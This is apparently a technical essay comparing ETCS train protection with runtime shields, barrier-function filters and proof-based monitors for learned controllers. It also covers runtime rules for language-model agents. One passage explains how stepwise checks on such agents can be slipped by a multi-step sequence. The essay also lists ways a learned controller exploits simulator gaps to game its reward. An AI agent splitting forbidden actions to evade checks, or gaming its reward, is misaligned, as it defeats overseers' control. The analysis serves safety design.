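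If the equations of motion are simple enough, engineers can calculate the recovery region. They look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps decreasing while the trusted controller is running. States where this quantity has the same value form an ellipsoid, and a system that starts inside it stays inside. The recovery region is the largest such ellipsoid that fits within the limits. Where no precise model exists, as in some chemical plants, engineers may have to find the region by experiment.

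Sha's case for a simple fallback rests on a formula for the reliability of software:

R = e^(−kCt/E)

R is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent developing it, and k is a constant. Suppose k, t and C are all 1 and E is 10.

- One complex program that receives all the effort has a reliability of 90%.
- Three versions that share the effort equally and vote on the result have a reliability of 83%, even if their faults are independent.
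- A program with a tenth of the complexity and half the effort has a reliability of 98%.

In the last case, the other half of the effort can go into a complex program with a reliability of 82%. That program fails more often than it would with the full effort, but its failures don't endanger the system as long as the simple program works. The formula is an assumption that fits Sha's general claims about software, not a measured law, so the percentages show the direction of the effect but are a poor guide to its size.

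Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

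Sha also describes a version that checks individual commands. The decision module rejects any command that might make the system unstable and accepts the rest. It needs to judge only whether the state that follows is still recoverable, not whether the command is a good one.

For this to work, Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the trusted software, that the trusted software runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. The recovery region must also match the physical system. If a brake or an aircraft's control surface breaks, the trusted controller may be unable to recover from states inside the region.

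### Shielding for reinforcement learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) replaces the trusted controller with a table of safe actions computed in advance. Computing the table requires a safety rule, written in a formal language that can express conditions such as "always" and "in the next step". It also requires an abstraction, a simplified model of everything the environment might do in response to each action.

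The computer then treats safety as a game:

1. The environment chooses what happens next from everything the abstraction allows, and the shielded system answers with an action.
2. The computer finds all states from which the system can keep to the safety rule forever, whatever the environment does. These form the winning region.
3. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in the winning region.

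Their example is a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The game for this problem has 602 states, and an ordinary computer built the shield in less than a second.

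A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) calls these pre-shielding and post-shielding. In pre-shielding, the agent chooses from a list of safe actions. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces the action if it is unsafe.

Post-shielding works even with a controller that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. However, a controller trained with the shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always corrects them. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalising the controller for each corrected action, but this does not guarantee that unsafe actions disappear from its final behaviour. The shield therefore has to stay on after training.

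Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then force a violation. Any unnecessary caution therefore comes from the abstraction. If the abstraction assumes a maximum inflow of 4 litres per second when the real maximum is 2, the shield will block the valve too early.

They tested the method on robots in small grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation, and the shielded one never crashed. In *Seaquest*, the shield kept to both safety rules without changing the agent's performance. In most of the other tests the shielded agents learned faster, partly because they could learn from several actions in one step. The grid-world shields used a precise model of the environment,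 so those tests do not show what happens when the model is wrong.

### A train on a grid

A small example shows how a shield plans ahead. A train has d cells left before the end of its authority and runs at a speed of v cells per step. In each step, the agent changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the train then moves forward by the new speed.

If the train brakes in every step from now on, it covers v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to zero. The total is v(v − 1)/2, so a state is safe if

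d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

This has the same form as a braking curve. To check an action, the shield works out the new speed and distance and applies the rule to them. With three cells left and a speed of 2, it gets these results:

| Action | New speed | Cells left | Cells needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 2 | 0 | Allow |
| Hold speed | 2 | 1 | 1 | Allow |
| Accelerate | 3 | 0 | 3 | Block |

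If the train accelerated, it would reach the end of its authority and then run three cells past it, even with full braking from that point on. A checker that looked only at the next position would allow the acceleration, because that position is not past the end.

Suppose an agent requests acceleration at every step. The train starts from rest with ten cells left, and the shield replaces each unsafe request with the nearest safe action.

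| Step | Cells left before | Speed before | Action after the shield | New speed | Cells left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Accelerate | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | Accelerate | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | Accelerate | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Brake | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Brake | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Hold speed | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | Brake | 0 | 0 |

The train stops exactly at the limit. It takes six steps to cover the ten cells, and no safe controller could do it in fewer. The shield adds no time in this example because its model of the train is exact.

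Real brakes are less predictable, so some shields work with probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that calculates the risk of every action in every state and hides actions above a risk limit from the agent. In one test, the agent learns to cross slippery ground next to lava, in separate runs without a shield and with risk limits of 1% and 0.1%. The limit determines how far the agent must stay from the lava. In a second test, an opponent tries to catch the agent, and the shield allows no risk even if the opponent always makes its best move.

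The train example works the same way. Suppose a brake command fails to reduce the speed once in 100 steps. For a train at speed 2 that brakes as hard as it can, the risk of passing the end is:

| Cells left | Risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99% |
| 2 | 1.01% |
| 3 | 0.02% |

The original rule allows a speed of 2 with one cell left. A risk limit of 1% or 0.1% requires three cells, so the railway gives up two cells of track at this speed to allow for unreliable brakes. The limit applies to each decision separately, so an agent that repeatedly takes actions just below it can build up a much higher total risk.

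The calculation assumes that brake failures are independent, but on slippery rails a first failure makes a second much more likely. If the brakes stopped working altogether after the first failure, the risk with three cells left would be about 2%, a hundred times the calculated figure, and the shield would still allow the speed.

### Control barrier functions

A table of safe actions suits problems with a limited number of states, but a train's speed and position vary continuously. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) instead uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive or zero when the system is safe and negative when it is not. The controller may let h fall, but the maximum allowed rate of fall shrinks as h approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

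For a train with a distance d left, a speed v and an assured braking deceleration a, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2a)

which is the distance left over after full braking. The permitted acceleration u follows in three steps:

1. The distance d shrinks at a rate v, and the speed changes at a rate u. Therefore h changes at a rate of −v − vu/a.
2. The barrier condition requires this rate to be at least −γh, where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses.
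3. Solving for u, when the train is moving, gives u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

If the agent's requested acceleration satisfies the condition, the filter applies it. Otherwise, the filter applies the largest acceleration that satisfies the condition. The table gives the results for a train at 160 km/h whose agent requests 0.3 m/s². The assured deceleration is 0.7 m/s² and γ is 0.1 per second.

| Distance left | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Acceleration after the filter |
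|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 m | 1,089 m | 1.02 m/s² | 0.3 m/s² |
| 2,000 m | 589 m | 0.23 m/s² | 0.23 m/s² |
| 1,855 m | 444 m | 0 | 0 |
| 1,600 m | 189 m | −0.40 m/s² | −0.40 m/s² |
| 1,411 m | 0 | −0.70 m/s² | −0.70 m/s² |

The filter intervenes gradually, unlike a switch to a fallback controller. At 2,000 m it only trims the request, and it requires full braking only when h reaches zero.

A smaller value of the constant γ makes the filter more cautious. The train may hold its speed until h falls to v/γ, the distance it covers in 1/γ seconds. With γ at 0.1, this gives a margin of 10 seconds. A small γ also slows short moves close to the end of the authority. Suppose the train starts from rest with 20 m left and the agent keeps requesting 0.3 m/s². With γ at 0.1, the filter limits the train to about 1 m/s when 10 m remain, and going from 10 m to 1 m takes about 22 seconds. With γ at 1, the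 same stretch takes about 4 seconds, but the margin at high speed shrinks to 1 second.

In more complicated systems, such as a walking robot, many motors act at once, and several combinations of commands may satisfy the condition. A computer finds the best one in each control cycle by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. Ames and colleagues include the performance goals in the same problem but give the safety condition priority.

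The simplest choice for the train, setting h equal to the remaining distance d, would not determine how hard the filter should brake, because d changes at the rate −v, which does not contain the acceleration. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, covers problems of this type and limits on what the motors and brakes can do. The function used above avoids both difficulties because it includes the speed and never demands more than the assured deceleration while h is positive.

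Keeping a system safe does not ensure that it reaches its goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes how a system can settle at a point other than its target and stay there. A robot that has to walk around an obstacle might stop in front of it, because every step towards the goal would bring it closer to the obstacle.

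### Shielded learning for trains

Most earlier work on reinforcement learning for trains did not use shields. *How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (Zhao, 2023) lists 11 studies and how they deal with speeding. Four penalize the agent for speeding, which discourages it but does not prevent it. Two include the speed limit in their model without explaining how the learning algorithm respects it. Zhao also describes an exception, Shield SARSA, which combines a shield with a standard learning algorithm to plan energy-efficient speed profiles for high-speed trains without exceeding the limit.

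Zhao applies post-shielding to metro trains. When the agent chooses an unsafe action, the shield supplies a set of safe ones. A search program then simulates the next few steps for each and picks the action with the highest expected reward. A second network learns from the best complete runs, so it can eventually drive with little help from the shield.

The tests simulate eight sections of line 17 of the Chengdu metro in China, in both directions. Zhao uses two common learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Neither exceeded the speed limit in any of the 16 cases. The table shows the average number of times the shield stepped in per run after training, as a range over the 16 cases.

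| Algorithm | Shield only | Shield, search and second network |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 18 to 104 | 0 to 0.34 |
| DDPG | 19 to 136 | 0.2 to 27 |

With the shield alone, the agents relied on it dozens of times per run, a dependence Alshiekh and colleagues had warned about. The second network almost removes this dependence for SAC but only reduces it for DDPG. Fewer interventions matter if the shield itself fails, but they do not make the shielded train safer in the simulation, where the shield caught the unsafe actions anyway.

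With each algorithm, the trains' average running time was longer than scheduled in 15 of the 16 cases, and about 10% longer over all 16. The average delay exceeded Zhao's 30-second margin in two cases with SAC and three with DDPG. The agents used less energy than the real trains in almost every case, but this is not a fair comparison because slower trains normally need less energy. Zhao does not report the running times of the unshielded agents, so it is unclear how much of the delay comes from the shield.

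Zhao also replaced the agent with a constant request for full power. The shield then had to intervene in 64% to 87% of steps, depending on the section. This is a useful test because constant full power is close to the worst a driving agent can do, although Zhao uses it only as a benchmark for the trained networks.

Another test shows that a shield guarantees little about performance. Zhao took networks trained on one section and ran them on the others. On one section the train took 391 seconds instead of the scheduled 204, and the shield never intervened. On another it took 1,147 seconds instead of 276, with 38 interventions. The shield enforces a safety rule about speed, which does not require the train to arrive on time.

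The shield was fast enough for practical use. Most calculations took less than 0.02 seconds on a desktop computer, and a train's control cycle usually lasts 0.2 seconds.

The journal version, *Autonomous Operations With a Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Urban Rail Transit* (Zhao, Xun and colleagues, 2025), describes the same framework and also evaluates it on 16 sections. Both publications concentrate on the speed limit. The example rule in the earlier paper keeps the train between 1 and 119 km/h and forbids switching directly between power and braking. It does not require the train to stop before a given point, so a shield built from this rule alone would not stop a train from running past the end of its movement authority.

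### When the model is wrong

Zhao tested robustness by randomly altering the agent's commands. Each command had a 10% to 50% chance of being changed by up to half of full power or full braking. The speed curves remained very similar to the originals, with a correlation above 0.985. But the train's weight, resistance and maximum braking always matched the model, so the test does not show whether the shield would work on wet rails or with worn brakes. The zero in the overspeed column means that the shield prevents overspeeding when its assumptions hold.

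A filter based on a barrier function can act too late if the rails allow less braking than its model assumes. In the example above, the filter lets a train at 160 km/h hold its speed until 1,855 m before the end. If the rails allow a deceleration of only 0.5 m/s², the train needs 1,975 m to stop. Even with full braking from that point, it would pass the end by 120 m, and the overrun would be longer because the filter asks for full braking only later. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to systems whose equations of motion differ somewhat from the model. This helps with small errors, but a designer still has to decide how large an error to allow for.

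The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues stops blocking actions once the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. The shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction, so the game then counts as won and every later action leads to another winning state. An engineer would want the shield to become stricter at that point. The observation that ends the guarantee could trigger an alarm or a switch to a trusted controller, as in Simplex.

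In a doctoral thesis, Fiorino objects that a shield needs a model of the environment in advance, which makes it unsuitable for learning methods that don't use one. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that this is the main drawback, but argue that nobody can tell which actions are unsafe without at least an approximate model. They point out that the model only has to cover what matters for safety. For the train, that means speed, distance and braking, and the agent can learn about energy use and passenger comfort by itself.

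One way around the objection is to build the shield from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts with a small shield and enlarges it as the agent gains experience. Each update uses one set of data to propose a larger set of safe states and a separate set to certify it, because a shield tested on the same data could pass simply by fitting those particular runs. The method works with any learning algorithm, but it needs an initial shield that someone already trusts, and its guarantee is probabilistic and applies only to a certain class of environments.

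### Rules for language-model agents

Developers have begun to apply runtime checks to agents based on language models, which can run commands, edit files or operate other software. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a small programming language for such checks. Each rule has three parts:

- The trigger is an event, such as the moment before the agent acts, a change of state or the end of the task.
- The check is a condition that has to hold for the rule to apply.
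- The enforcement is what happens next. The rule can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a different action or tell the language model to examine its own plan.

A developer could write a rule that runs before the agent deletes a file and asks the user for permission if the file is outside the project folder. This resembles post-shielding because the rule sits between the agent and its environment and can replace an action.

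Unlike the grid shield, these rules have no model of what happens afterwards. The grid shield blocks acceleration with three cells left because it can calculate that the train would be unable to stop later. A rule about files checks only an action and its immediate circumstances. If an agent first copies confidential data into a folder and later makes that folder public, each step may pass its own check. A developer can write a rule against this sequence only after thinking of it.

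The available evidence for such rules is therefore weaker than for shields in the strict sense. Developers can test the rules on a set of tasks and count how many dangerous actions they stop, but the result depends on which tasks the developers choose. Unlike the proof about the train on the grid, it does not cover every possible action. Asking the language model to examine its own plan is the weakest form of enforcement, because the untrusted component is checking itself. Stopping the agent or asking the user keeps the decision outside the model, although a user who receives many such requests may start approving them without reading them.

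## How ETCS supervision compares with runtime shields

ETCS supervises ATO much as a runtime shield supervises a learned agent, which suggests that a shield could make a learned controller safe in the same way. However, ETCS depends on features of the railway that most other settings lack.

### The corresponding parts

| Role | ETCS and ATO | Runtime shields |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | Driving function | Learned agent or complex controller |
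| Limit | EBI | Switching boundary, or edge of the safe region |
| Fallback | Emergency brake | Trusted controller, or a replacement action |
| Safe outcome | Standstill before the supervised location | Any state from which safety remains certain |
| Advance information for the controller | Predicted EBI | List of allowed actions |

ETCS is most like the Simplex architecture. ATO sends its requests straight to the train, and ETCS does not intervene until the train reaches the EBI, when the emergency brake takes over completely. A filter based on a barrier function would start limiting the requests much earlier. Simplex can return control to the complex controller once the system has recovered, whereas ATO stays off after an ETCS intervention until the driver engages it again.

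The predicted EBI resembles the list of allowed actions in pre-shielding, since both give the controller advance information about the limit. But a pre-shielded agent cannot choose an action outside its list, while a faulty driving function can ignore the prediction and exceed the EBI.

The two fields also calculate the limit in much the same way. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) describes software that finds such limits automatically. An engineer supplies the possible actions, the equations of motion and the safety goal, and leaves the conditions for each action blank. For a simple ETCS train, the software found the same two conditions as the proofs described earlier: how much track the train needs to stop, and how much must remain for it to accelerate safely. The second has the same form as the EBI formula. The software also found that the train may always brake, whereas ETCS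 gives no credit for braking already under way.

### One proof method for both fields

The theorem prover KeYmaera, which Platzer and Quesel used for their ETCS proofs, also works for other vehicles. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists proofs about lane control for cars, left-turn assistance at junctions and collision avoidance for aircraft. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, adds ground robots and the airliner collision avoidance system ACAS X, which engineers verified with KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera.

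Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, apply the same method to controllers that learn:

1. Engineers prove that a set of control choices is safe for a model of the system. The proof usually leaves several safe choices at any moment.
2. Software derives two checks from the model, each with its own proof of correctness. The controller monitor tests whether an action is one of the proven choices. The model monitor tests whether the last observed movement fits the equations of motion.
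3. While the model monitor passes, the agent may choose only proven actions, and any learning algorithm can do the choosing.
4. If the model monitor fails, the agent may choose any action, since the proof no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer then reward the agent for returning to conditions that the model covers.

They prove that the original safety result carries over to the agent, both during and after training, as long as the model monitor never fails. They contrast this with Simplex, which reuses a trusted controller but not the proof about it. Their experiments use a simple model of a car that keeps its distance from the car ahead, and they call the results preliminary.

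A model monitor would be useful on a train because it could detect, for example, that the train was slowing at 0.5 m/s² under full braking instead of the assumed 0.7. The ETCS braking calculation has no such check, although one during ordinary service braking could reveal poor grip before an emergency. The fourth step, letting ATO choose any action, suits a train less well. When the brakes are weaker than expected, full braking is still the best way to stop short of the supervised location, and allowing any other action would make matters worse.

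### Eight points of comparison

| | ETCS | Shields for learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| What is guaranteed | A very low rate of exceeding the speed and distance limits given to ETCS | The system follows a formal safety rule, if the model is right |
| Dimensions of motion | One, along the track | One for a train, two in a grid world, many for a walking robot |
| Source of position and speed | Onboard sensors and balises, with a stated error | Often exact values from a simulator |
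| Who declares the path clear | Interlocking and train detection | Usually nobody, so the model or sensors must cover obstacles |
| Is stopping safe? | Nearly always | Depends on the system |
| Who checks the model | Train operator, infrastructure manager and independent assessors | Usually the researchers who wrote it |
| Expected interventions | Rare, each an emergency stop | Two an hour to more than 20 a minute in Zhao's metro tests |
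| Certification evidence | Safety case, SIL 4 development, tests | Proofs about models, simulations |

The last three rows need some explanation. Under the ETCS rules, suppliers have to prove that their own equipment meets the safety targets. UNISIG also requires them to state exactly where that equipment ends and to show how they control hazardous events, both those on its list and any that arise from their own design. Shield software is moving towards less scrutiny by the user. A developer using *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does not have to write or even inspect the model behind the shield. This is convenient for research, but an independent assessor would have to inspect that model. In the test on slippery ground, the shields let through a small number of safety violations during training, as expected when a shield accepts a small risk.

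Fulton and Platzer argue in *Safe AI for CPS* that systems such as self-driving cars and drones have become too complex for testing alone to establish their safety, which is a good reason for researchers to rely on proofs. However, a proof does not show that its model describes the real system. Railway assessors and brake tests address that question.

The intervention rates come from Zhao's results, in which the SAC agent with the shield alone needed 651 corrections over the 16 cases, or roughly 1,000 per hour at the scheduled running times. With the search and second network it needed about 1.5, or 2 per hour. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines an interference with a pre-shielded agent as a moment when the agent would have chosen a forbidden action if it had no restrictions. Such interferences do not appear in the agent's log unless someone also records what it would have done without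 the shield. ETCS interventions are much easier to count, because each one stops or slows a train.

### Does the argument transfer?

ETCS makes ATO safe only with regard to speed and distance, and other systems and people cover the remaining hazards. It is therefore wrong to argue that a shield will make a learned controller safe because ETCS makes unrated software safe. Even the protection ETCS does give needs a simple model of braking, a separate system that establishes which track is free, and a fallback that nearly always works. The table gives a rough judgement of where these conditions hold.

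| System | Simple model of motion | Path known to be clear | Stopping is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train under ETCS | Yes, except on slippery rails | Yes for other trains, except in On Sight mode | Nearly always, but not with a fire in a tunnel |
| Car | For its own braking on a dry road, but not for other road users | No | Often, but not in a fast lane |
| Drone | Only in calm air | Only in reserved airspace | Hovering is, until the battery runs low |
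| Factory robot | Yes, for an arm with a known load | Only inside a fence | Usually, unless it has to balance |
| Software agent | No | No, though access controls can limit what it reaches | Often, but it may leave a task half finished |

#### The model

A train has one direction of travel, and the main uncertainty in its model is how well the brakes will work. Braking on wet rails is still extremely hard to model, according to ERA. A model of a car also has to cover what other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians might do. If it allows for every possible movement, the car can hardly move, but if it allows only for reasonable ones, the guarantee fails when someone behaves unreasonably.

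Several researchers reply that the shield can learn the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for each unknown probability that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield then allows only behaviour that is safe for every value in the range, so the system is safe with high confidence during and after learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rebuilds the shield as data arrive. In its tests, the first update came after 1,000 training runs and changed the shield the most. Until then, an optimistic version of the method treats almost all actions as safe, which would be unacceptable for 1,000 runs of a real train. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* uses several models because one is not enough in varied surroundings, and its model updates preserve the safety proofs.

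These methods suit systems that can collect data easily, but they are less suited to rare failures. To show by observation alone that a train's brakes meet the strictest ETCS confidence level, which allows one failure in a billion, an engineer would need about three billion brake applications without a failure. Railway engineers can simulate the brakes instead, because they know how the brakes are built.

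Probabilities also make it harder to avoid making a shield too strict. Suppose an agent may take a total risk of 10% during a task, and two optional actions each carry a risk of 6%. The agent can safely take either action but not both. A shield that always forbids one of them also blocks the safe case where the agent takes only that action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows that, for this reason, there is in general no single most permissive safe shield. ETCS avoids the problem by setting the confidence level for each brake application separately, so the total risk depends on the number of emergency stops.

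#### The clear path

ETCS can rely on the interlocking and train detection to establish which track is free, except in On Sight mode, which resembles the situation a car is always in.

Most proofs about learned controllers assume that this difficulty does not arise. Fulton and Platzer's 2018 paper, for example, assumes that the agent can observe the entire state directly. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies the need for hand-made state descriptions as a major drawback of existing methods and tries to extend formal guarantees to agents that learn from images. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) proposes writing safety specifications for the vision system itself.

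Another approach builds the shield for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and must estimate the rest. According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), such an agent may still break its safety rule if the shield's model has the wrong structure. The model must include the possibility that a pedestrian will step out from behind a parked van, but it does not need the exact probability.

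Any shield is only as reliable as the information it uses. If a car has to brake for an obstacle once an hour and its sensors miss one obstacle in 10,000, even a perfect shield would let the car hit something once every 10,000 hours on average. That is 100,000 times the rate that UNISIG allows for dangerous failures of the ETCS trackside.

#### The fallback

For a train approaching the end of its authority, Kabra and colleagues call braking the dominant strategy, meaning that if constant full braking cannot keep the train safe, nothing else can. The software therefore only needs to consider braking when it calculates the limit. Other problems require a controller to switch between actions, perhaps by steering around an obstacle and then braking. For these, Kabra and colleagues calculate which states are safe if the controller may switch up to a fixed number of times. Their method also guarantees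 that at least one safe action is always available, as a fallback requires. Problems that need more switches make the calculation harder and require more equipment to work during the manoeuvre.

Under normal signalling, a train that has stopped on the open line is also protected from being hit from behind for as long as it stands there, because the next train's movement authority ends before the occupied section. A car that stops on a motorway has no such protection. Its safest fallback may be to drive onto the hard shoulder, which requires working steering, a clear lane and a correct estimate of where the lane is.

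A software agent is simple to stop, but it can delete a database or publish a password in a single step, and stopping it afterwards does not undo that. A shield therefore has to check each irreversible action before it happens. Access controls are the closest equivalent of the interlocking, because they determine which files and networks the agent can reach. The railway argument transfers better where these controls are strict and separate from the agent, but only to harm that the controls can prevent.

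### A learned driving function under ETCS

A railway could use ETCS to protect a train driven by a learned controller. ERA lets suppliers choose the algorithms that plan speed and stopping. Haxthausen and colleagues report a rule that forbids AI-based software above SIL 1, but it would not exclude a learned driving function at GoA2, where the driving function has no safety rating. ETCS would calculate the same EBI and command the same emergency brake.

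By contrast, if the provisional ratings from Europe's Rail stand, a learned component could plan the speed of a driverless train, a SIL 1 task, but conventional programs would have to control the motors, brakes and doors.

At GoA2, the more immediate difficulty is the number of emergency stops. If each of the 2 corrections per hour in Zhao's best results became an ETCS intervention that delayed the train by five minutes, the train would lose 10 minutes in every hour. There would probably be fewer interventions than corrections, because a shield may correct commands that would not bring a train to the EBI. Still, a controller that is acceptable with a shield may cause too many emergency stops to be usable under ETCS.

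Training with a shield can hide this problem. The shield corrects a command and the run continues. Zhao notes that an agent requesting constant full power may still complete its journey because the shield slows the train whenever necessary. Under ETCS, the first intervention would end automatic driving. A training simulator should therefore reproduce this and count the full delay.

Even a well-trained agent will use some of the available margin. Suppose each second of margin before the EBI adds one second of running time, and the controller's timing varies around its target with a standard deviation of one second. The table shows the margin that minimizes the average time lost for each delay the reward might assign to an emergency stop.

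| Delay assigned to an emergency stop | Best margin | Approaches that end in an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2.2 s | 1 in 80 |
| 5 minutes | 3.1 s | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 minutes | 3.8 s | 1 in 12,000 |

Optimisation therefore pushes the controller towards the limit, but only until the expected penalty for an intervention outweighs the time saved. If the reward does not penalise emergency stops, the best margin in this example is zero or less, and at least half of the approaches end in an emergency stop. A supplier who tunes a conventional driving function faces the same trade-off, but can set the margin directly and inspect it afterwards. With a learned controller, the margin may vary from place to place for reasons that are hard to discover. Retraining can change it everywhere, so intervention counts from the old version no longer apply.

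A reward that counts only delay also does not account for slippery rails, on which late braking can carry the train past the supervised location. Developers can correct this by simulating poor grip and penalising an overrun much more heavily than an emergency stop.

### Hazards outside the reward

ETCS limits what the agent can gain by speeding or braking too late, but many other ways of saving time or energy remain open. An agent will find those that the simulator rewards, whether or not they are safe on a real train. Zhao's reward counts energy, punctuality and passenger comfort, and gives credit for electricity recovered during braking. The agent's only inputs are the train's location, speed and running time. This may be adequate for a simulated metro train, but it would be risky elsewhere:

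| Reward | What the agent might learn | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered electricity | Brake a freight train with the locomotive's motors alone | Wagons push together and one derails |
| Running time | Apply power before the wagon brakes have released | A coupling breaks |
| Energy use | Start with the holding brake partly on, if the simulator leaves out the brake's drag | The brakes overheat |
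| Punctuality | Ignore a speed restriction that only ATO receives, if the simulator omits it | Someone on a platform is hurt |

A programmer could make any of these mistakes too, but a learning algorithm searches for whatever improves its reward, so it is more likely to turn a gap in the simulator into repeated behaviour. A simulator that treats a freight train as a single mass has no couplings to break, so applying power early appears to have no downside. Training on a real train would expose the agent to these harms, but only by letting them occur.

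The supplier could block some of this behaviour with simple rules, applied by a second shield between the learned controller and the train. The shield could limit the locomotive's braking force at each speed, enforce the waiting time before applying power, and apply the restrictions from the Journey Profile. It could also keep the train below the predicted EBI, which would reduce the number of emergency stops. However, it would have no safety rating because it would be part of ATO. To count as protection, the checks would have to run in a separate system that has a rating, such as the TCMS. The limit on braking force is a good candidate for this because checking it requires only the train's speed and the force requested.
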